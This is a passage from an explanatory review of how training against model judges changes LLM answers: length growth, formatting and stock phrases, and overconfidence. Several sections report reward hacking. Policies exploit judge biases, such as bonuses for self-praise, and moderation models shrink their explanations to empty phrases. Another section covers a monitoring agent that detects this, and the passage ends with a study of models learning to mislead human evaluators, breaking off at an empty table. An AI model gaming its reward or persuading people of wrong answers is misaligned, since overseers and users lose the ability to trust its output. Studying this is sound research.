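Some developers train in rounds, using each new model to generate answers for the next round. If each round also takes the latest model as its reference policy, the KL penalty no longer keeps the policy close to the original model. In the example above, the average length would rise from 200 tokens to 272, then 344, then 416, so a barely visible preference would double it in three rounds.

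An early example is *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model graded its own answers out of five and was then trained with DPO on pairs of its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Over two rounds, its average answer length on AlpacaEval rose from 1,092 to 1,552 and then to 2,552. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then to 20.4%.

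Yuan and colleagues note that length may have contributed to those win rates. In their own blind comparison of answers to 50 prompts, the later models also beat the baseline by wider margins. So human judges saw gains too, though a small group of authors may share a model judge's preference for longer answers. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a worse case, in which a 7-billion-parameter model trained for three rounds of DPO with no length penalty wrote answers about three times as long as GPT-4's, some of them with meaningless repetition. Its length-corrected win rate was far below the uncorrected one.

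### Newer judges

The reward models of 2023 were weak. The WebGPT reward model agreed with human labels only 61.5% of the time, so the policy might have learned something other than length from a better judge. More recent runs suggest that training against stronger judges still often lengthens answers, but that the effect depends heavily on the prompts.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, used GRPO to train two models with 8 billion parameters on a mixture of mathematics, code, translation and conversation. With GPT-5 as the judge, the average answer grew from 153 to 203 tokens for Llama 3.1 and from 1,064 to 1,462 for Qwen3. The paper reports that these answers were 30% longer than those of models trained partly on rules that a program can check, but its own average lengths imply a larger gap. Training with the GPT-5 judge led to answers 43% longer for Llama and 48% longer for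 Qwen than training with RLAR, a system that chooses a suitable reward for each prompt.

The extra length came with some real improvement. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with checkable answers, training with the GPT-5 judge raised accuracy from 60.5% to 72.0% for Llama and from 32.0% to 92.0% for Qwen. But Llama's accuracy on a harder mathematics test fell by 6.6 points. Conversation scores also rose, but GPT-5 awarded them, so any bias it has toward longer answers would have affected both the training and the evaluation.

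Dedicated reward models behaved differently in the same experiments. Feng and colleagues tested three of them on both policies, and answers became shorter in four of the six runs. One of them, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, shortened the answers of both policies. But the same reward model lengthened answers in *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026).

Yin and colleagues kept the training algorithm fixed and varied only the prompts and the reward. As the prompts moved from mathematics to general web questions to open conversation, policies trained on the reward model wrote increasingly long answers to AlpacaEval prompts. Policies rewarded only for a correct final answer wrote shorter ones. A plausible reason is that answers to a mathematics problem differ mainly in correctness, while answers to a request for advice can differ in many other ways. Feng and colleagues used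 a mixture made up mostly of tasks like mathematics problems.

Length explained little of the improvement that Yin and colleagues measured. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which an LLM judges answers to difficult user requests, the policy trained with the reward model on conversation won 79.4% of comparisons, while the policy trained to get mathematics answers right won 64.2%. Correcting for length and formatting lowered these figures to 77.0% and 62.8%, which narrowed the gap by one point.

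Even when training improves answers, the improvement may not require the extra length. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained Qwen3-8B against a reward model, both with plain GRPO and with a version that scales the reward down for longer answers. The second version gained as much reward with significantly fewer tokens. Its answers grew moderately at first and then became shorter. At least some of the growth under plain GRPO was therefore unnecessary by their measures. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) similarly reports that answers could lengthen rapidly during training against a model that compared pairs of answers. A bonus for brevity among good answers then reduced verbosity by 30% without loss of accuracy.

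The largest growth appears in runs with no effective KL penalty. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) used several judges to train policies on legal and financial tasks. With every judge, answers grew from about 1,900 tokens (legal) or 2,400 (financial) to about 4,900, just under the cap of 5,000. By the end, the cap was cutting off 35% to 96% of answers. It is unclear from the study whether the added text was useful. Answers also grew in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, where the judges worked from lists of criteria and length nearly tripled.

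A cap on the length of the judge's input can also hide growth in the output. *CoRe* (2026) describes a policy that rewrites search queries for a video service and was rewarded by a relevance model. That model slightly favoured queries that shared more words with the videos, so the policy learned to add clauses naming several things the user might have meant. The system also cut every query to a fixed length before scoring it. Text past the cut therefore didn't lower the score, and an overlong query still earned a respectable score for its opening. The developers needed two separate penalties, one for length within the limit and another for exceeding it.

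### A bias in the training algorithm

Answers can also grow because of how an algorithm averages over tokens. Call the normalised reward that GRPO gives to answer $i$ its advantage, $A_i$. It is negative when the answer scored below its group's average. For a group of $G$ answers, and leaving out the cap on the size of each update, GRPO tries to raise

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i} \log \pi(y_{i,t})$$

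where $n_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$ and $\pi(y_{i,t})$ is the probability of its $t$-th token given what came before. The division by $n_i$ spreads the advantage over the whole answer.

If a 100-token wrong answer and a 1,000-token wrong answer both have an advantage of −1, each token of the short answer gets a weight of −0.01 and each token of the long one gets −0.001. The policy learns to avoid the short mistake much more strongly, so its wrong answers gradually get longer. Right answers gradually get shorter, because a short right answer gets a larger positive weight per token than a long one.

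Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias while studying why DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained to solve problems with checkable answers, wrote longer answers as training went on. Many people had read the growth as a sign of deeper reasoning. The researchers proposed Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO that divides by a constant instead of the answer's length and no longer divides by the group's standard deviation. They compared the two methods on a small Qwen model and a set of mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

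Answers grew longer under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO as the reward rose. After the reward levelled off, they kept growing with ordinary GRPO but largely stopped growing with Dr. GRPO, which also made wrong answers much shorter. The averaging in ordinary GRPO therefore explains part of the growth in reasoning models, and the rest seems to come from longer reasoning that reaches more correct answers.

Other experiments fit this account. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that a policy trained with GRPO's averaging wrote longer answers when wrong than when right. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on correct and incorrect answers together produced longer output than training on correct answers alone. The overall effect of the bias is less certain. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the opposing effects of good and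 bad answers in GRPO roughly cancel, leaving a small net effect. By that reasoning, the net effect is towards longer answers when most attempts fail and shorter ones when most succeed.

These studies mostly concern rewards for correctness, but the same arithmetic applies with a model judge. Even a good answer receives a negative advantage if the judge scores it slightly below the others in its group, and it is penalized less if it is long.

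The bias is also older than GRPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues examined five public programs for PPO and found that all of them divided the loss by answer length, although the PPO formula does not. One of the five was TRL, the library that Singhal and colleagues used, so the averaging may have affected their results too. It was probably not the main cause, because the same library produced shorter answers on Stack once they balanced the preference data. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, too, length changed with the prompts and the reward, even though their version of PPO gave every token equal weight.

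*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code written by language models, names both the judge's preference and GRPO's averaging as plausible causes of needlessly long programs. According to the review, nobody had directly studied how either one affects code quality.

### When answers shrink

If a reward depends only on the final answer, it doesn't directly encourage the policy to write more, and the text before the answer can become short and empty. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) saw this at Meta in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*. They trained models to explain their reasoning and then decide whether posts and accounts broke the company's rules. The reward depended only on whether the verdict matched the correct label. During training, explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some became a few empty phrases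 followed by "true" or "false".

Liu, Lu and colleagues call this reward hacking, since the policy received the reward without producing the reasoning they wanted. The shrinkage also made the rate of factual errors seem to improve, mainly because a shorter explanation contains fewer statements that could be wrong.

A reward that ignores length has a slope of zero, so the formula at the start of this section gives no change in length. Something else must have favoured short explanations, and it may have been the algorithm. Liu, Lu and colleagues used GRPO with a method of normalising whole answers from a variant called GSPO, partly to reduce length bias. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* finds that the bias is more pronounced in GSPO than in GRPO. The bias should favour brevity when a policy is right most of the time, which happens soon when there are only two possible verdicts.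 Nobody has tested this explanation on the moderation models, and they may have written little simply because they often didn't need more to reach the right label.

Mathematics and audio tasks show the same variety. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median answer from two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters became shorter during training on checkable rewards, whereas DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's answers grew longer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), answers shrank almost to nothing when the reward covered only the outcome, but grew without limit when the researchers also rewarded the reasoning and left out their length penalty.

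Training against a model judge doesn't always make answers longer. In one health-advice run in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, the average answer fell from 808 tokens to about one token within 40 training steps, and the policy ended up scoring worse than before training.

At Meta, Liu, Lu and colleagues restored the explanations by adding two rewards, one for staying within a target length range and one for the quality of the reasoning, graded against a rubric. They measured the results with the F1 score, which combines the share of violations a model catches with the share of the violations it reports that are real. For a Qwen2.5 model, the length reward alone raised F1 from 0.47 to 0.54, and adding the rubric reward raised it to 0.60. For a Qwen3 model, the length reward made no difference, but adding the rubric reward raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.61. Both models scored highest with the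 two rewards combined, though the test sets were small and the margins of error wide.

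## How do formatting and stock phrases spread through a model?

Formatting and stock phrases spread in stages. A judge picks up a slight preference from its training data, the policy learns that a feature such as bold type raises its score, and developers may then train later models on the policy's answers. Each stage can make the feature far more common. But reinforcement learning can only reward what the policy writes, so the policy must already use the feature occasionally.

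### From preference data to a judge

Zhang and colleagues traced bold type and lists through the first two stages. They started with 71,600 preference pairs from UltraFeedback and deleted those that contained the feature under study. They then added a small number of pairs in which the rejected answer was the preferred one with the feature removed. They trained a reward model on each mixture, starting from the chat model Llama 3 8B Instruct, and tested it with the same kind of edited pairs they had used on existing judges.

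| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

Adding 0.7% means at most about 500 pairs. That few can have a large effect because the two answers in each added pair differ only in formatting, so the reward model can fit them only by scoring the formatting itself. The rest of the data contained no bold or lists, so it did nothing to counter the bias. Ordinary preference data is messier, and a few hundred biased pairs would probably have less effect there.

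With no added pairs, the reward model chose the bold version 57.5% of the time, although its training data contained no bold type. A likely source of the remaining preference is the chat model it was trained from, which already used a lot of bold. Cleaning the preference data therefore doesn't guarantee a neutral judge.

### From the judge to the policy

A reward model's preference for bold text and lists affected even the answers chosen by best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. Zhang and colleagues sampled answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct and kept the one that scored highest with a reward model biased towards both features. As they increased the number of samples, the share of chosen answers with bold rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose with the reward model trained without the added pairs.

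For the main training comparison, the researchers chose a starting model that almost never used bold and trained it in three ways against the reward model biased towards both features. Offline DPO used the starting model's answers to all 60,000 prompts. Iterative DPO split the prompts into three rounds, and the latest model wrote the answers for each round. In PPO, the model wrote new answers throughout training.

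| | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval win rate, corrected for length | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

Iterative DPO and PPO increased the use of bold much more than offline DPO did, apparently because the policy generates new answers throughout training. Offline DPO learned only from the original model's answers, of which about one in 270 contained bold, so the reward model had few bold answers to score highly. After a round of iterative DPO, bold answers are more common, so the next round has more of them to reward. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, because one round of iterative DPO on 20,000 prompts produced about as much formatting as offline DPO on all 60,000.

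Formatting can compound over repeated rounds, just as length can. Iterative DPO took the latest model as its reference policy in each round, so at the optimum a fixed bonus $b$ for a feature would multiply the odds of using it by $e^{b/\beta}$ every time:

$$\text{odds after } k \text{ rounds} = \text{original odds} \times \big(e^{b/\beta}\big)^k$$

The rise from 0.37% to 26.9% multiplied the odds of bold by about 99, as three rounds would if each multiplied them by 4.6. Offline DPO multiplied them by about 12. A bonus can't raise the odds of a feature that never appears, because multiplying zero odds still gives zero.

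The three methods also differed in other ways, such as the starting KL coefficient, which was much smaller for PPO than for DPO (0.01 against 0.1) and would have let PPO move further from the starting model. Heavy formatting can also appear without deliberately biased data. Zhang and colleagues measured two models that other groups had trained from the same starting point with different reward models. The one trained with iterative DPO used bold in 41.5% of answers, and the one trained with PPO used it in 7.9%.

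The effect on quality is less clear. Accuracy on GSM8K's mathematics problems changed by less than four points in either direction, while iterative DPO more than tripled the AlpacaEval win rate. Some of that gain may reflect the formatting, because AlpacaEval's judge, GPT-4, favours bold text and lists, and the win rate was corrected only for length.

### Words and openings

Stock phrases are harder to count than asterisks, because a phrase that is empty in one answer may be useful in another. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, define a verbal tic as a recurring expression with little connection to what the passage needs. They note that frequency alone can't identify a tic, since technical terms often have to be repeated. They also distinguish tics from sycophancy, which depends on whether the model agreed with something it should have disputed. Their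 review found few comparable measurements of the newest models so far.

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that human preferences contribute to stock wording. Juzek and Ward had two versions of a small Llama model, one from before chat training and one from after, continue the first halves of about 9,900 medical abstracts. The verb "underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words before chat training and 124.9 times after. The chat version used 814 words significantly more often than the earlier version, and all but one of those more often than the human authors had.

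Chat training includes other steps besides preference training, so this comparison can't show whether preference training is the cause. Juzek and Ward therefore tested whether people prefer the overused words. They built 30 pairs of abstracts with similar content and length. In each pair, one abstract used many of the words and the other used few. They recruited 400 people from countries where AI companies often hire labellers. In the 4,039 ratings that passed their quality checks, people chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

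This preference is slight, a score difference of about 0.1, but training with a weak KL penalty can turn even a gap that small into a strong habit.

The result doesn't explain every overused word. "Nuanced" had the largest relative increase, yet people chose the wordier version in only 46.6% of the pairs where that version contained it. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out to the raters. They also can't rule out that other features of the preferred abstracts, such as sentence structure, influenced the ratings.

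Explanations for patterns larger than single words are more speculative. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) attributes the "not X but Y" construction mainly to marketing prose in web text and to preference training. It acknowledges that the role of preference training is inferred, because it compares chat models with people and not with the same models before that training. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) proposes that frequent em dashes are a remnant of Markdown. A tendency to structure text would produce headings and bullet points when the model can format freely, and dashes when it can't. If so, telling a model to write plain prose would not remove the tendency.

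Training meant for another purpose can also produce stock openings. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used a lie detector to decide which answers needed careful labelling, then trained policies on the resulting preferences. They asked GPT-4o to look for repeated patterns in the policies' answers. The patterns were mild in Llama models, such as opening with "Certainly" and closing with an offer of more information. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, opened nearly every answer with "Unfortunately", usually followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose".

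Many of those Qwen answers were truthful, and Hollinsworth and colleagues think the model had learned an opening that scored well whatever came next. Each training prompt contained sensitive information, and in one example the honest answer had to tell a user that her personal data had leaked. "Unfortunately, I must inform you" is a natural way to begin such an answer, so the model may have been rewarded for the phrase because it appeared in honest answers.

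### The goblin metaphors

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such habit through several commercial models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the model using "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, though the increases didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

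The creatures became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found them concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. Its instructions called for "playful use of language", which explained part of the difference.

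To find the rest of the explanation, OpenAI compared answers the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without either word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets audited. That figure doesn't show how much higher the reward was. OpenAI doesn't say what kind of judge produced the reward.

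The reward applied only when the model was following the Nerdy instructions. But as creature words became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. The same policy produces both kinds of answer, and nothing in the training guaranteed that a habit learned with the instructions would appear only with them.

Stock phrases also spread through reused training data. OpenAI reports that a reward for playfulness made creature words more frequent in a model's answers, some of those answers were used for supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate given text), and the next model then used the words more readily. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

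OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and similar creatures, and filtered its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. It never had the Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI instructed its coding agent, Codex, not to mention goblins and several other animals unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction appeared twice in the published prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

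The audit and the parallel rise with and without the Nerdy instructions are good evidence that the reward contributed. A direct test would be to retrain the same model without that reward, but OpenAI does not report doing this. The further rise in GPT-5.5 is consistent with the reused-data explanation, but GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI had found the cause, so the reward may have affected that model too.

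A controlled experiment shows that altered training data is enough to create this kind of habit. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) planted five habits in separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B, including cheerfulness, formality and one they named "Goblin Weave". For each habit, they rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts in the supervised data and created new preference pairs for 5% of the prompts in the DPO data. All five habits appeared in the trained models. The researchers altered the supervised data too because the original model lacked some of the habits, and preference training can hardly teach a model something it almost never does.

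### Timing the exploitation

Neither OpenAI's data nor an ordinary training run reveals exactly when a policy starts to exploit its judge, because nobody knows what score the answers deserved. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL to get around this. It calculates the training reward from two judges:

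$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b$$

The first judge grades the answer against a list of criteria and gives the score $J_{\text{unbiased}}$. The second only checks for a chosen feature and sets $b$ to 1 if it is present and 0 if not. In the main experiments $\alpha$ was 0.5, a large bonus relative to a quality score between 0 and 1. The researchers record the quality score and the bonus separately, so they can see whether a rising reward comes from better answers or from the bonus.

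"Unbiased" here means only that the score excludes the added bonus. The first judge is a language model and may have its own biases. In a small check, its scores differed from those of two of the researchers by an average of 0.095.

Wang, Hao and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small model, to follow instructions and to answer health questions. They tested each task with four bonuses, one at a time, which rewarded particular words, a fixed three-part format, warm or blessing phrases, and praise for the answer itself. The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings. It never found the bonus for warm phrases when following instructions or the one for format when answering health questions, probably because such answers were rare in those tasks.

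The researchers counted exploitation as having started when the average gap between the biased and unbiased scores exceeded one threshold while the share of top-scoring answers containing the feature exceeded another. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the starting point that came up most often.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset (training step) | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
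| Health | Warm phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio measures whether the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones during the first 60 steps, before exploitation began. If 20 of 100 good answers contained it and 10 of 100 bad ones did, the ratio would be $(20/80)/(10/90) = 2.25$. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in bad answers. Features with higher ratios were mostly exploited earlier. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that training on quality spreads these features along with the good answers that contain them.

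A little algebra makes the argument clearer. If $q$ is the unbiased score, answers with the feature lead those without it by an average of

$$\alpha + \big(\mathbb{E}[q \mid b=1] - \mathbb{E}[q \mid b=0]\big)$$

When answers with the feature tend to be worse, the term in brackets is negative and cancels part of the bonus. But with a bonus of 0.5, those answers would have to be much worse to cancel all of it.

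A feature's rarity may matter as much as its link with quality. GRPO compares answers only within a group, so the bonus has no effect on a prompt unless at least one answer contains the feature. A small policy rarely praises its own answers unprompted, which alone could explain the late onsets. The odds ratio doesn't measure how common a feature is, and the evidence for it comes from only six main runs. It is also unstable; for format, it was 1.01 over the first 30 steps and 0.86 over the first 60.

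Once exploitation had begun, most features spread quickly, but format, the hardest for the policy to produce, spread slowly. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the particular words every time but the format only 66% of the time. A larger bonus made exploitation start earlier but didn't make it spread faster. For format, raising $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset from step 316 to step 262, but the share of answers with the format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% whatever the bonus.

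### The cost to quality

After training, Wang, Hao and colleagues tested the policies on benchmarks close to their training tasks and on Arena-Hard, which covers more general requests.

| Policy | IFBench (instructions) | Arena-Hard | HealthBench (health) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 10.3 | 42.8 | 10.3 |
| Trained without a bonus | 33.3 | 8.5 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 9.5 | 44.4 | 10.5 |
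| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 8.5 |
| Bonus for format | 27.3 | 7.0 | – | – |
| Bonus for warm phrases | – | – | 43.2 | 10.7 |

The first Arena-Hard column belongs to the policies trained on instructions and the second to those trained on health questions.

Every policy that exploited a bonus did worse on its own task than the policy trained without one. On the instruction-following task, all three also did worse than the model did before training. These losses mostly didn't show up in Arena-Hard scores. The policy that learned to praise its own instruction-following lost 8 points on IFBench, but scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard than before training.

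Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that some of the learned habits appeal to Arena-Hard's judge, which would mean that the training judge and the evaluator share a preference. The benchmark may also be too hard to separate these policies, since all of them scored around 10 or lower, and training without any bonus moved the score by almost two points in one case. It still showed some losses, with scores of 7.0 for format and 8.5 for self-praise on health questions.

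### Finding the onset from training logs

Real training runs have no separate unbiased score, so developers have to spot exploitation in the answers themselves. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an LLM agent to do this. It has access to the prompts, the criteria, the policy's answers and the total reward at each step, but not to which part of the reward came from the bonus. The agent compares early answers with late ones, generates a hypothesis about what changed, measures how often the suspected feature appears and then narrows down the step at which it took hold.

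Across the six exploited runs, the best version of the agent's estimates of the onset were off by a total of 120 steps. Most of that error came from the format run, where the change was gradual and the agent's answer still fell within the plausible range. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by 198 to 420 steps, depending on the model behind it. A simpler monitor, which judged sampled steps one at a time, raised no alarm in three of the six runs. Also showing it the reward didn't help, presumably because a phrase such as "feel free to ask" looks harmless unless it is seen at the end of many answers.

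The agent was better at identifying when a change began than what the change was. In the health run that rewarded the phrase "feel free", it placed the onset five steps early and cited the phrase as evidence, but labelled the problem as growing length. At about five cents per run, the agent is cheap enough to use routinely. But all six runs contained exploitation of a single known feature, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without exploitation, or how well it would handle several habits spreading at once.

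## Does this training make answers sound too sure?

Training against a model judge sometimes makes answers sound too sure. Many reward models score a confident answer above a hedged one, even when the confident answer is wrong. In some experiments, training on such scores pushed the trained model's stated confidence close to 100%. In others, stated confidence barely moved, probably because the training prompts didn't ask the model to state its confidence. Training can also make wrong answers more convincing to people without changing the model's stated confidence.

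### Confidence, tone and persuasion

*Stated confidence* is an explicit estimate, such as "I am 90% sure". *Confident tone* is the absence of hedges such as "I think" or "this may be wrong". *Persuasiveness* is how likely an answer is to convince its reader, which depends on the argument as well as the tone. For example, a model asked whether 91 is prime might answer, "91 is prime. It's odd, it doesn't end in 5, and its digits don't add up to a multiple of 3." The reasons are true but the conclusion is false, and the answer includes no stated confidence.

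A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

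Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a model answers 20 questions, ten with a stated confidence of 90% and ten with 60%, and gets six right in each group. The gaps are 30 points and zero, so the calibration error is 15 points.

A low calibration error doesn't make the confidence useful. If the model had given 60% confidence every time, the error would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A second measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means confidence separates right from wrong perfectly. The model in the example scores 0.5, no better than chance, because it was right equally often at both levels.

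### What reward models prefer

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models respond to stated confidence itself. They took pairs of chosen and rejected answers from a standard test set and added a confidence score out of 10 to each answer. When the same answer appeared once with a high score (7 to 10) and once with a low one (0 to 3), the reward models consistently favoured the high-confidence version, for both chosen and rejected answers. When the chosen answer had low confidence and the rejected answer had high confidence, the models picked the rejected answer much more often than they did without the scores.

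Tone has a similar effect on newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on questions about mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. If a reward model can tell right from wrong, its scores should follow this order:

$$r(\text{right}) \ge r(\text{right, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong})$$

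Contrary to the last part of this order, all five reward models in the study scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. Hedging the right answer also made them less accurate at scoring it above a wrong answer, by 22.6% on average. Four of the five were recent models near the top of the field.

The preference for confident answers probably starts with people. *Reward Bias Substitution* collects studies in which human raters marked down expressions of uncertainty and were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text. It also cites an audit of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the reward models that penalised hedges. That model rewarded invented supporting details, such as a made-up quotation from a named official, that a strong LLM judge rated poorly.

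A judge's preference for confident answers, like its preference for long ones, can start out as a sensible guide to quality. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and hedges on 7 of those and on 15 of the 30 it gets wrong. Then 63 of its 78 unhedged answers are right (81%), compared with 7 of its 22 hedged ones (32%). A judge with no other information should favour the unhedged answers.

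Now suppose that the reward model adds 0.23 to the score of any unhedged answer, right or wrong, and that $\beta$, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.1. At the optimum, the odds of hedging on every question fall by a factor of $e^{0.23/0.1}$, or about 10. The policy then hedges on 1% of the questions it gets right and 9% of those it gets wrong. About 96 of its 100 answers are now unhedged, and only 72% of these are right, so a reader can trust its unhedged answers less, even though the policy is as accurate as before.

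Models sometimes write more when they are unsure, because they add qualifications and alternatives. Training against a judge that favours both long and confident answers therefore won't necessarily remove hedges. It depends on which preference is stronger.

### What happens to stated confidence

A reward model can only change how a policy states its confidence if the policy states it during training. Leng and colleagues ran what amounts to a test of this. They trained Llama 3 8B with PPO on about 20,000 prompts, then repeated the training after adding a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. Both runs used the same reward model. These are the results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, when the model answered without reasoning first:

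| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 71.8% | 20.8 | 92.6% | 0.59 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 17.3 | 93.7% | 0.58 |
| PPO with confidence requests | 77.5% | 22.2 | 99.7% | 0.51 |

The third column is the sum of the first two. Calibration error is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so average confidence can't exceed this sum. The two are equal if the model is overconfident at every confidence level, which is likely here.

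Ordinary PPO barely changed the model's stated confidence on this test. When the training prompts included confidence requests, the model seems to have learned to claim near-certainty almost every time, and a score that is nearly always 10 out of 10 gives the reader almost no information. On the other five tests, the same sum was between 98.8% and 100%, and AUROC stayed close to 0.5.

Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse, but their results are mixed. They tested each model on six datasets, with and without reasoning before the answer. For Llama, calibration error fell in 9 of the 12 tests, apparently mainly because accuracy rose while confidence stayed high. On GSM8K math problems with reasoning, accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9% and calibration error fell from 43.7 to 25.7 points, although average confidence may have risen by about a point. For Mistral 7B,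 calibration error rose in most tests, but usually by less than a point.

Other evidence suggests that ordinary training need not inflate stated confidence. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, 600 steps of GRPO without a length penalty left a policy's stated confidence at about 80% and its accuracy unchanged. The prompts were general requests, and few are likely to have asked for a percentage. The paper also cites a 2022 study of the probabilities that models assign to multiple-choice answers. Training on human feedback appeared to damage their calibration, but a single rescaling of all the probabilities largely repaired it, so most of the information about which answers were doubtful had survived.

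Leng and colleagues compared two public models with their versions from before PPO or DPO. After this training, the models mostly stated confidence near the top of the scale, while the earlier versions used more of it. Public models can also differ from their earlier versions in other ways, so the more controlled paired PPO runs are better evidence of the cause. Those runs suggest that the risk of overconfidence is greatest when developers ask for confidence scores during training and leave the reward model uncorrected.

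Tone may change even when stated confidence does not. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, one study found that people rated output from models trained by reinforcement learning as more assertive than output from models trained on fixed preference data. But the models also differed in their starting points and training data, so the study doesn't show that the training method caused the difference.

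### Convincing people of wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured persuasion directly. They trained language models to answer questions and write programs, then asked people whether the output was correct.

For question answering, Wen and colleagues used PPO to train a version of Llama 2 7B, which read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. They trained it against two reward models in separate runs, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they trained DeepSeek-Coder 7B without a model judge. They rewarded each program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, and chose this rule because their evaluators mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

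The evaluators were 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students experienced in Python. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and could consult the passage or run the code. They earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| | Questions, specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs, two simple tests |
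|---|---|---|---|
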